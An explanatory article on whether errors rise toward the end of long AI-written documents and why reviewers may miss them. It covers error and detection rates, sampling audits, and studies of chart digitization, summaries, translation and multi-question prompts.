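# Does accuracy fall toward the end of long AI-written or AI-edited documents, and do reviewers notice?

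## Checking a long AI-written document: the basic quantities

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a report of several dozen pages in minutes. Checking it takes much longer, because someone has to look up the figures and open the citations. That person needs to know whether the text becomes less accurate toward its end, and whether reviewers miss more errors in some parts than in others.

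Suppose a model has written a 60-page market report from a folder of source documents, and a reviewer has time to check only about six pages properly. The reviewer has to choose which pages to check, then decide what the results imply about the other 54.

Large consultancies have recently got this wrong in public. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (Irish Times, 2026) covers marketing reports for the Middle East that contained hallucinations, meaning content that a model has made up. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) describes an accusation that one paper contained as many as 15 fictitious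 citations and case studies.

A count of 15 invented citations and case studies is hard to interpret without the total. They would make a paper with 20 citations and case studies worthless, but in a paper with 600 they would be 2.5% of the total. Measuring accuracy therefore requires dividing the document into units, the smallest pieces that can be right or wrong by themselves, such as a claim, a table cell or a plotted point. At ten units a page, the market report has 600, and the reviewer can check 60. A unit's position is how far into the output it appears, given either as a count (the 540th unit) or as a share of the whole (90% of the way through).

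### How a model writes a long text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model processes the instructions, the source documents and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and appends it, then the process repeats. Sixty pages take roughly 40,000 steps.

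This does not rule out planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representations while it wrote rhyming couplets, and found that it had a rhyme ready before it started the second line. When researchers suppressed the representation of the planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

What the model has already written, including its mistakes, still affects what it writes next. If page 8 gives the wrong market size, the forecast on page 40 may build on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes every token after an error as conditioned on a "corrupted prefix". Even so, accuracy need not fall as the text gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) contains a simple model in which each earlier error adds to the chance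 of a later one. If all steps are equally hard, the failure rate rises with every step, but it need not rise if some steps are harder than others. For example, a closing section of easy restatements could be more accurate than the analysis before it. The paper offers this as an intuition and fits no data to it. Whether accuracy falls therefore has to be measured, and the measurement is easy to get wrong because several different quantities are called "errors".

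### Rate, count and the chance of any error

The error rate is the share of units that are wrong. The error count is the number of wrong units, and it grows with length even when the rate stays constant. The chance that a document contains any error also grows with length, much faster than most people expect.

We assume for now that errors are independent, so one wrong unit doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong. At a constant error rate of 1%, each unit is right with probability 0.99, and a document of *n* units is free of error with probability 0.99 to the power *n*.

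| Units in the document | Expected number of errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% |
| 600 | 6 | 0.2% |

Only about 13% of 200-unit documents contain no errors, and almost no 600-unit documents do. Someone who compares short AI-written memos with long AI-written reports will therefore find that most memos are fine and almost every report has an error, even though the model was equally accurate throughout. Reading a single report from the front can be misleading in a similar way. At ten units a page, the first error appears around page 10 on average, so the reader sees several correct pages before an error and may suspect that the model became less accurate. Someone who read the same report backwards would have the same reason to suspect its beginning.

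The independence assumption may not hold. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute a well-known version of this calculation, which applies it to single tokens and concludes that long outputs are bound to fail. They argue that errors cluster because once a model has written something false, the text that follows tends to agree with it. Their paper synthesizes other people's results and has no new measurements, but a simple example shows how clustering would change the calculation. Suppose that errors come only in blocks of four, so that a 200-unit document has 50 blocks, each with a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The error rate per unit is still 1%, but the chance of an error-free document is now 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. The 13% is therefore a baseline for unrelated errors. Real documents with the same error rate may be error-free more often,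 with more errors in those that do have them.

Data from OpenAI suggest the same, though not conclusively. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart OpenAI published with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that its responses averaged 7.2 correct claims. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses of that length would contain at least one, but the chart shows a major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses. For the older model o3, the same calculation gives about 70%, compared with 22.0% in the chart. Part of the gap arises because the response figure counts only major errors. Some of it may also arise because errors cluster in a few bad responses, but the published averages are not enough to separate the two effects.

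How much a new model seems to have improved also depends on which of the two measures is used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from early 2026, reports that individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but full responses are only 18% less likely to contain any error. With ten independent claims per response, cutting the error rate per claim by a third, from 12% to 8%, lowers the chance of any error by only about a fifth, from 72% to 57%. The gap was wider for GPT-5.5. In its system card, the document that reports a model's test results, OpenAI found that claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. A reader who wants many correct facts would therefore notice the improvement much more than one who wants a response with no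 errors.

These comparisons for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from conversations in which users had complained of factual errors. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026) that absolute error rates on such conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use. For ordinary prompts, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing, in five domains that include law, finance and business research. So 1% is a reasonable figure to use in calculations, at least for short answers by a model with web access.

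It also helps to check what a published percentage is a percentage of. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86% on the same test. These add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. By the definition used here, the error rate on that test is about 37%, which is 86% of the 43% of questions not answered correctly.

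### Positional decline

Positional decline means a higher error rate in later parts of an output than in earlier parts of the same output. Neither the error count nor the overall error rate can reveal it. For example, two 600-unit reports could each contain six errors, an overall error rate of 1%. In the first report, the errors are scattered throughout. In the second, one error is in the first 500 units and five are in the last 100, so the error rate rises from 0.2% to 5%. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found a decline of this general kind in long summaries.

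People also use "late" to mean late in the source document or late in a series of edits. A sentence on page 50 of the market report may rest on a table on page 4 of a source document, and the model may have rewritten the sentence three times since the first draft. The table's position in the source matters separately from the sentence's position in the report, because models can use material from some parts of a long input better than from others. An edit pass is one instruction that a model carries out on a whole document, such as "shorten this" or "make the tone more formal". In each pass, the model can damage a correct sentence on page 2 as easily as one on page 50.

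In practice, the effect of position in the output is hard to separate from the effects of position in the source and the number of edit passes. A summary that follows the order of its source will draw its last paragraphs from the source's last pages, so errors at the end could come from either position. A report that has gone through ten edit passes may contain many errors that were absent from the first draft, and someone who sees only the final version can't tell which pass produced them. Attributing errors to position in the output requires holding the number of passes fixed and tracking where in the source each unit came from.

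### Errors reported and errors present

Reviewers can miss errors, so the errors they find may understate the error rate, which we have so far treated as known. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. Like the error rate, it can vary with position in the document.

Write *e* for the error rate at some position and *d* for the detection rate there. Out of *N* units at that position, *e* × *N* are wrong, and the reviewer finds a share *d* of those. Per unit, then:

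**errors reported = error rate × detection rate**

This holds only if every reported error is real. If the reviewer also mistakenly flags a share *f* of the correct units, the reported error rate rises by *f* × (1 − *e*). This is a serious problem when errors are rare, since mistaken flags on 1% of the correct units would add almost one percentage point. It is sensible to check each flag a second time and count only the confirmed errors.

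Now let the error rate double over the length of a document, from 2% to 4%, while the reviewer's detection rate halves, from 80% to 40%. Per 1,000 units at each end:

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong units | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors reported | 16 (1.6%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Errors left in the text | 4 | 24 |

The reviewer reports an error rate of 1.6% at both the beginning and the end of the document, but after the reviewer's corrections, the end contains six times as many errors as the beginning. Anyone who looks at the reports alone will wrongly conclude that the document is equally good throughout.

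If the error rate stayed at 2%, the same fall in detection, from 80% to 40%, would lower the reported rate from 1.6% to 0.8%, and the text would seem to improve as it went on. If a reviewer instead learned what the model tends to get wrong and went from catching 40% of errors to catching 80%, the reports would show a decline in accuracy that isn't there. The reported rate can also stay flat while the true error rate rises or falls, provided that detection changes enough in the opposite direction. Each position in the document gives one equation with two unknowns, the error rate and the detection rate, so the detection rate has to be measured separately, for example by planting errors in the text.

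Automated checkers can also miss errors. The error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 come from another language model that searched the web for evidence against each claim. OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that models which detect errors "may make errors themselves". A measured rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1% if the checker finds four in five errors, or 2% if it finds two in five.

### What a sampling-based audit assumes

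In a sampling-based audit, a reviewer selects some of a document's units at random, with a known probability for each unit, checks them against the evidence, and uses the share that are wrong to estimate the share in the whole document. Financial auditors have long used a similar method. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British auditing standard on sampling, requires that every item have a chance of selection, and reserves the term "statistical sampling" for random selection evaluated with probability theory. It also expects the auditor to be clear beforehand about what counts as a misstatement. A reviewer of AI-written text also needs to decide beforehand what counts as wrong, or the definition will change from page to page.

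A random draw requires no assumption about how the error rate changes with position. If the errors are concentrated in the last pages, the draw will still sample those pages in proportion to their length. A busy person is likely to read the first six pages instead, and must then assume that the rest of the document is like its opening. In the report with five of its six errors in the last 100 units, the first six pages can contain at most one error and will probably contain none.

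A random sample can still miss errors by chance. If 6 of the 600 units are wrong and the reviewer draws 60 at random, there is a 53% probability that the sample contains no wrong units. Auditors call this sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of everything, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A single random sample also gives only one overall error rate, so an audit meant to find a decline in accuracy toward the end has to draw enough units from each part of the document to compare them.

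In its basic form, the audit assumes a detection rate of 100%, so any unit the reviewer passes as correct is correct. The Financial Reporting Council classifies failures of this assumption separately, as non-sampling risk, and one of its examples is "failure to recognize a misstatement". A larger sample does not raise the detection rate. Suppose the first half of the market report has an error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, and the second half has an error rate of 4% and a detection rate of 40%. A reviewer who checked all 600 units would find about ten of the 18 errors, split evenly between the halves. More than seven of the eight or so remaining errors would be in the second half.

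A low detection rate does less harm if it is constant. If the reviewer found 80% of the errors everywhere, the reported rates would be 1.6% and 3.2%. Both are a fifth too low, but the second is still twice the first, so the decline in accuracy would be clear. An audit can therefore get the trend right even if the reviewer misses many errors, as long as the reviewer misses the same share throughout the document.

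## How to measure whether errors rise with position

To find out whether accuracy falls toward the end of a document, the analyst splits the output into units, judges each unit against a reference, groups the units by position, compares early and late parts of the same document, and treats each document as a single observation in the statistics. Each of these five steps can create a false decline or hide a real one.

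### Splitting the text into units

The way an analyst splits a text changes its measured error rate. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, discuss a sentence that puts France's population in 2026, without its overseas departments, at 64.5 million. If only the year is wrong, an analyst who treats the sentence as one unit marks all of it wrong, while one who splits it into the population, the year and the exclusion marks a third of it wrong. But small pieces are harder to check, because nobody can say whether France has 64.5 million people without knowing the year and the territory. Liu and colleagues therefore check the pieces together and score them separately.

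The main danger in comparing error rates by position is that sentences in one part of the document may contain more details than sentences in another. If each detail has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 2% of sentences with two details will contain an error, as will almost 6% of sentences with six details. Suppose the market report opens with plain prose and closes with sentences full of figures. If errors are measured per sentence, the report will seem to get less accurate toward the end, even though the model is equally accurate on every detail.

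Repetition causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues count a repeated unit once, which brought their scores closer to those of human annotators. In a long report, counting repeats also affects where the errors seem to be. If page 8 gives the wrong market size and the conclusion repeats it, an analyst who counts both will record an error at the end, although the model made no new mistake there. Counting each claim only where it first appears shows whether the model makes more new mistakes as it goes on, while counting every occurrence shows how many wrong statements a reader of the last pages will meet.

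### Judging each unit against a reference

The reference is whatever the analyst checks the units against, such as the source documents or the web. It may cover some parts of a document better than others. In FActScore, a widely used method, a language model checks each claim in a biography against a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore's verdicts on 786 claims with those of people who could search the whole internet, and they agreed on only 70% of the claims. For example, FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact was on the film's page but not on the page about the subject of the biography. The paper's own method, which adds a web search when the Wikipedia page does not support a claim, agreed with people on 89%.

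If a biography begins with well-known facts and ends with obscure ones, a check against Wikipedia will reject more true claims near the end, because Wikipedia is less likely to cover them. Accuracy will then appear to fall even if it doesn't. It helps to record "no evidence found" separately from "contradicted by the evidence". If only the first category grows toward the end, either the model is inventing more or Wikipedia covers fewer of the claims, and someone has to look up a few by hand to tell which.

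The judge can also be less accurate in some parts of a document than in others. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that language models mark fewer errors in a translation when given a longer text at once. Judging units one at a time, in random order and with enough context to understand them, reduces this risk.

### Grouping by position and comparing within documents

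An analyst can group units by absolute position, such as units 1 to 50 and units 101 to 200, or by relative position, such as the first and last quarters of each document, and compare the groups. Relative groups help someone with a finished report decide where to look for errors. Absolute groups are better for testing whether accuracy depends on how much the model has already written, because the 300th unit may be in the middle of one report and at the end of another.

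Reducing the groups to a single number can mislead. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* divides each summary into fifths and subtracts the score of the last fifth from the average of the first four. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the scores on sources of about 1,000 tokens were 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The formula gives a drop of about three points for the last fifth, but the scores fell only between the first and third fifths.

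Absolute groups have a different weakness because only long outputs reach late positions. Suppose 100 short reports have 100 units each and an error rate of 1%, and 100 long reports have 600 units each and an error rate of 3%, perhaps because they cover harder subjects. Within each report, the error rate stays constant from start to end. But if the analyst pools all the units, the first 100 positions have an error rate of 2% and the later positions have 3%, because only the long reports are left. Comparing early and late units within each report removes this false decline in accuracy. The analyst can also compare only outputs of similar length.

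Errors also cluster within documents, since one report may rest on a bad source and another on a good one. Twenty reports with 600 units each therefore contain much less information than 12,000 unrelated units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey statistics:

**design effect = 1 + ρ × (*n* − 1)**

Here *n* is the average number of units per document, and ρ measures how alike units from the same document are, with 0 meaning no more alike than units from different documents. If ρ is only 0.02, the design effect is about 13, and the 12,000 units give about as much information about the overall error rate as 920 independent units would. For a comparison by position, the simplest remedy is to subtract the early error rate from the late one in each report and test whether the 20 differences tend to be positive.

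The late parts of a document may also be harder to write. A forecast at the end of the market report leaves more room for error than the company descriptions at the start, and no way of grouping the units will remove that difference. One partial check is to score human writing of the same kind. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* does this for news summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's scores were lowest at the end, while the scores of human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. A more direct test is to have a model write the same content early in one output and late in another.

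### A worked example: reading data points off charts

Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) ran such a test in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*. Their task was chart digitization, which means recovering the numbers behind a plotted figure. A dense scatter plot can contain hundreds of markers, and the model writes down their coordinates one after another. The output is therefore already split into similar units, and software can check each one against the chart.

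The researchers tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Four were general-purpose: Qwen3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The fifth was a version of Gemma that the researchers had trained further on 22,285 biomedical charts. These are not the strongest models available, and OpenAI describes Luna as its lowest-cost version of GPT-5.6. The researchers tested the models on 175 panels from real biomedical articles (115 scatter plots and 60 line charts) and on 300 synthetic charts, for which they knew the position of every point.

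An extracted point counted as correct if it lay within 0.02 of a real marker, on axes scaled from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of extracted points that are correct, so the error rate is 1 minus precision. This tolerance is strict, and many of the errors are small misplacements. On real scatter plots, Luna's overall precision was 55% at a tolerance of 0.02 but 89% at 0.05.

Goel and colleagues divided each output into quarters in the order it was written. Within each chart, they subtracted the first quarter's precision from the last quarter's, and they used the chart as the unit of analysis. On real scatter plots, precision fell in all five models, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Luna's precision fell from 61.4% in the first quarter to 49.1% in the last, and Qwen3.8 Flash's fell from 50.3% to 27.9%. The declines on synthetic scatter plots were smaller, between 4.9 and 9.5 points. The table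 gives the results under the standard prompt, along with two measures explained below.

| Model | First to last quarter, real charts | First to last quarter, synthetic charts | Same content written late instead of early | Outputs that collapsed, real charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −12.2 | −5.0 | −5.8 | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.2 | −4.9 | −5.8 | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −17.2 | −6.7 | −10.3 | 28.7% |
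| Qwen3.8 Flash | −22.4 | −8.6 | −23.2 | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, further trained | −13.0 | −9.4 | −23.9 | 62.6% |

Results by absolute position were similar. Luna's precision was 10.5 percentage points lower on points 100 to 199 than on the first 50. The number of points already written predicted errors better than the share of the output already written. After adjustment for each point's location and the density of markers around it, the number had a significant effect in 13 of 18 analyses and the share in only 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main exception, because the number had no significant effect in any of its four analyses.

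A short test would have missed an important difference between two models. Luna and the further-trained Gemma were about equally precise on the first 50 points of real charts, but Gemma's precision was 16.7 percentage points lower on points 100 to 199.

### Correcting for a thin reference

On the real charts, human annotators marked only a representative selection of the points in dense clouds. The models write the points from left to right, so if the annotators marked a smaller share of the points on the right, more of the correct points written late would count as wrong.

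To estimate this effect, Goel and colleagues split each chart's annotated points at random into two halves and scored one half against the other, as if a model had produced it. All of these points are real, so any fall in their score from left to right must come from the annotation. That score fell by 4.3 points. They then scored the models against the same halves. Luna's precision fell by 9.3 points from left to right, an excess of 5.0 points. Thin annotation therefore accounts for almost half of Luna's fall on this measure. The largest excess was 14.2 points, for Qwen3.8 Flash. An analyst could use the same method on prose by taking statements already known to be true from early and late parts of a document and checking how many the reference supports.

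The decline also appears on synthetic charts, where the reference is complete, so missing annotations cannot be the whole explanation. Precision also fell in most combinations of model and prompt when the researchers kept only outputs with no more points than the chart contained. This suggests that the decline does not come only from models listing every marker they can detect and then inventing more.

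### Reversing the writing order and mirroring the charts

The right side of a chart might still be harder to read. To separate the effect of the side from the effect of writing late, Goel and colleagues asked for the points from right to left. Only Luna followed this instruction reliably. Its precision on real scatter plots was as follows:

| | Written early | Written late |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the chart | 60.9% | 58.2% |
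| Right side of the chart | 51.7% | 48.5% |

Precision on each side of the chart was about three points lower when Luna wrote that side late. In the usual order, precision falls from 60.9% on the left to 48.5% on the right. The table implies that about three of those 12.4 points come from the order of writing and more than nine from the side of the chart, which includes the effect of sparse annotation.

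This probably understates the effect of order. In a chart with several data series, the model starts again from the same side for each series, so reversing the order moves many points only a short way through the output. On the 37 single-series charts where Luna followed the instruction most closely, the excess decline was 9.2 points in the normal order and disappeared in the reversed order.

For the other models, the researchers kept the prompt the same and flipped the data in each synthetic scatter plot horizontally, leaving the axes and legends in place. All the models still wrote from left to right, so content that had been at the end of the output was now at the start. On 100 single-series charts made for this test, models were 5.8 to 23.9 points less precise on the same content when they wrote it late, and the effect was significant in all five models. Three of them were also less precise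 on content that was originally on the right, whether they wrote it early or late. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this second effect was 7.4 points, larger than the effect of writing late.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the order of writing contributes to the decline, but they do not claim to have isolated its effect. Asking for the reverse order can change which points a model writes and how many. Mirroring a chart changes both where the content appears in the image and when the model writes it, and the legends stay in place, so they cover different markers. The two models with the largest order effects also completed fewer of the mirrored charts, 54 of 100 for Qwen3.8 Flash and 71 for the further-trained Gemma.

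Most tests that move content have similar problems. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026) tested models that listen to several recordings in a row, and moving the target recording also changed its neighbors and the amount of audio before it. Even repeating an identical prompt changed whether the answer was correct in 7 to 16% of cases, so each arrangement is worth running several times.

### Sudden collapse

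Average accuracy can fall from one quarter of a document to the next because outputs gradually get worse or because a few fail abruptly. Suppose a model is 60% accurate throughout, except that halfway through one output in five it starts inventing points and its accuracy drops to 10%. Its average accuracy over the second half is then 50%, although four outputs in five did not get worse.

Goel and colleagues found many such failures, which they call collapse. Partway through its output, the model stops following the image and writes a pattern instead, such as a regular grid, a copy of an earlier series or a run of evenly spaced values. Their program searches for these patterns and records where each one begins. It flagged 10.4% of Luna's outputs on real scatter plots and 71.4% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. It flagged none of the 300 sets of true points from the synthetic charts, so true data rarely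 contain these patterns. A flagged output can still contain correct points.

In half of the further-trained Gemma's collapsed outputs, the collapse began within the first 8% of the points. These outputs stay in the correct format and their values look plausible, so software that checks only the format will accept them.

Asking for more output made collapse more common. When the prompt set a minimum number of points, Luna's collapse rate on real scatter plots rose from 10.4% to 19.1%. The researchers had also left a rectangle empty in 60 of the synthetic charts. Luna placed 9 points in these rectangles under the standard prompt and 651 when the prompt set a minimum.

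### Splitting the charts into tiles

If long outputs cause the errors, shorter ones should reduce them. Goel and colleagues tested this with the further-trained Gemma. They divided each real chart into 12 tiles and ran the model once per tile, with the rest of the plot painted white. Recall, the share of the real points that the model found, rose from 48% to 67%. Overall precision did not change significantly.

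Within each tile's output, precision fell again, from 42.5% on the first 50 points to 24.0% on points 100 to 199. For whole charts, it fell from 51.3% to 34.5%. The researchers infer that accuracy depends largely on how much the model has written, and much less on how much of the chart it has to cover. This inference calls for some caution because the comparison includes only outputs with more than 100 points, which is a lot for a twelfth of a chart. In some of these outputs the model may already have been inventing points, as it did when it wrote points for 49 of 78 tiles that were completely blank inside.

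In another test, the researchers started the same model's answer with 20 to 200 correct points and let it continue. Its precision on the next 50 points was between 57% and 59% however long the beginning was. This suggests that a long stretch of correct text doesn't lower precision by itself, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 percentage points per 100 points already in the answer to a gain of 6.4, so the test can't rule out the decline of about 3 to 4 percentage points per 100 that they measured for this model elsewhere.

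### How far the chart results apply to prose

An analyst can use the same procedure on prose, but should not expect a decline of the same size. The models in the chart study got a large share of the points wrong from the start, while the error rates for ordinary prompts in the previous section were below 1%. A scatter plot also requires hundreds of nearly identical items from one image, which gives a model many chances to start repeating a pattern. Even among charts, none of the five models declined significantly on the real line charts, which needed only short outputs.

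Translation is the closest equivalent in prose, because each sentence has a known source and the same sentence can be placed early or late. Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, took sentences from the final parts of long talks and had two older models translate each one at seven different positions. The earlier position scored better in all but three of the comparisons that showed a significant difference. In the same study, TowerBase, a 7-billion-parameter model, repeated a long string of words in 64% of its translations of passages of about 2,000 tokens, usually near the end, compared with 1% for passages of about 256 tokens.

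Newer models did much better. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on about 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. To allow for hard sentences, they subtracted the average score of systems that translate each sentence separately. Quality still fell with position, but the rank correlation was weaker than 0.05 for every system. For DeepSeek-R1 it was about −0.03, which means the later sentence in a random pair scored worse about 51.5% of the time. But each article contributed only about 30 sentences, so this is weak evidence about a 60-page report.

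Zhao and colleagues ran a test much like mirroring on text that a model writes from its own knowledge. They had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on a person's career after an "early life" section of varying length. When the "early life" section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the share of correct claims in the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The parts of the market report most like the chart task are long tables that the model has copied from figures or scanned pages. A decline like the one on charts is most plausible there, so a reviewer should compare errors in the tables' first and last rows separately from the surrounding prose.

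## Where errors fall in text written in one pass

When a model writes prose in a single pass, where its errors fall depends on the task and the model. Small models' summaries tend to be weakest at the end. Newer models translate late sentences almost as well as early ones. In long stories, contradictions tend to come before or around the middle.

Earlier benchmarks of long output, such as LongWriter, LongGenBench and LongProc, mostly tested whether models could write thousands of words or follow a long procedure. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* points out that such benchmarks often don't check the text against a source document. Its experiments included that check and recorded where in the output the unsupported statements were.

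### Summaries of long documents

The 2025 study tested four models that were already small or cheap at the time: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. Each model was asked for two summaries of Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, a short one of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the article's length. The long summaries were much shorter than requested. For 7,000-token articles, the prompt asked for at least 1,400 words, but the models averaged between 751 and 925, or about two pages.

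The researchers measured faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports the text. Software split each sentence into single facts, and a second model scored how strongly each sentence of the source implied each fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each fact's final score was the highest it received. Even a true statement can score low if it combines two source sentences, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the facts are wrong. Using a different method, GPT-4 rated Llama's long summaries 79% to 87% faithful.

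The table shows the scores for long summaries in each fifth of the text, averaged over the eight source lengths. The last column is the average of the first four fifths minus the last fifth, in hundredths. (The paper's wording suggests the reverse subtraction, but its tables use this one.)

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
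| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

Llama and GPT-4o mini drop by almost the same amount, but GPT-4o mini gets a little worse in every fifth, while Llama stays level and then falls sharply in the last. Mistral hardly changes, and its weakest part is the beginning.

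Some of the paper's results seem to be mislabeled. In the main text, Llama's scores on 8,000-token sources fall from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. The appendix lists those numbers under GPT-4o mini and shows a smaller fall for Llama, from 0.74 to 0.67. A second appendix table also shows the smaller fall for Llama, so the table above uses the appendix figures. The scores for 1,000-token sources in the previous section, which fell from 0.77 to 0.69, probably belong to GPT-4o mini as well.

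By the paper's own measure, the drop is about as large in short summaries as in long ones, though the paper describes it as more severe in long ones. Averaged again over the source lengths, the drop in short summaries is 6.6 hundredths for Llama, 5.3 for Qwen, 9.7 for GPT-4o mini and 4.8 for Mistral. GPT-4o mini's short summaries have only about 170 words, so the amount of text already written is unlikely to be the main cause. Something about endings may matter more. Endings may score lower because summaries often close with a general statement, for example about a person's legacy. No single sentence in the source implies such a statement, so it scores low even if it is fair.

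Scores for the human-written news summaries in the same study recovered at the end, but this is only weak evidence against this explanation. Those summaries are lists of highlights from news sites, and such lists rarely end with a general statement. Human summaries that have a conclusion would be a better comparison.

Llama's long summaries of scientific papers, biomedical articles and government reports also scored lower in the last fifth than the average of the first four, at every source length. For government reports, the average score rose from 0.82 in the first fifth to 0.87 in the third, then fell to 0.80 in the last. Comparing only the first and last fifths would therefore show a difference of less than 0.03.

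These scores leave out some of the worst outputs. The models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs when summarizing longer sources, and the researchers excluded those summaries.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when computing the next one. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first and middle sentences, while Mistral gave all three about the same. The researchers interpret this as a sign that late errors come from relying too much on text the model has already written. The comparison can't establish that, because it covers only one model whose accuracy declines and one whose accuracy stays level.

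The researchers also tried four ways to reduce the drop, using Llama and 7,000-token articles:

| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Drop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarizing in chunks, then merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
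| Llama trained for long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Decoding that favors the source (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Summarizing in chunks worked best. The software cut each article into pieces of 2,048 tokens, Llama summarized each piece, and further steps merged the results. This raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Chunking shortened both the text Llama read and the text it wrote at each step, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

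The last column is misleading for two methods. AdaCAD has the largest drop only because it improved the first four fifths and left the last fifth unchanged. LongWriter's score fell by 0.15 from the first fifth to the last, although the column shows a moderate drop.

### Several questions in one prompt

Accuracy fell much faster in a question-answering experiment. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) collected five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics for a benchmark called SLAQ. In one prompt, for example, the questions are when the First Punic War took place, how long the Punic Wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The models answered each set of five questions both separately and in a single response.

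The 16 models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the combined responses, they answered the first question correctly 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points with each question.

This decline can't be a general rule about long text. If accuracy fell five points with each fact, it would reach zero around the eleventh fact, which might still be on the first page. Some feature of the task must cause most of the decline, and there are at least three candidates besides position in the output.

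The first is the order of the requests in the prompt. A model that answers the questions in order reaches the fifth request last, so SLAQ can't separate the effect of a request's place in the prompt from that of its place in the answer. Hennadii Kutomanov found in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) that the prompt's order can have an effect of its own. GPT-4o mini had to copy a text of random words while replacing some of them according to a list of rules. Kutomanov shuffled the list, so the later rules were no harder than the earlier ones. The model followed the first rules almost perfectly, but its performance got worse by a factor of about 1.7 each time the rule's number in the list doubled.

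Omissions could also contribute. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to mark a question as wrong if the response did not address it. A model that answers three questions well and skips two would therefore appear to become less accurate, even though it made no false statements. In the market report, this would show up as content missing toward the end, which a reviewer who checks only the claims on the page would not find.

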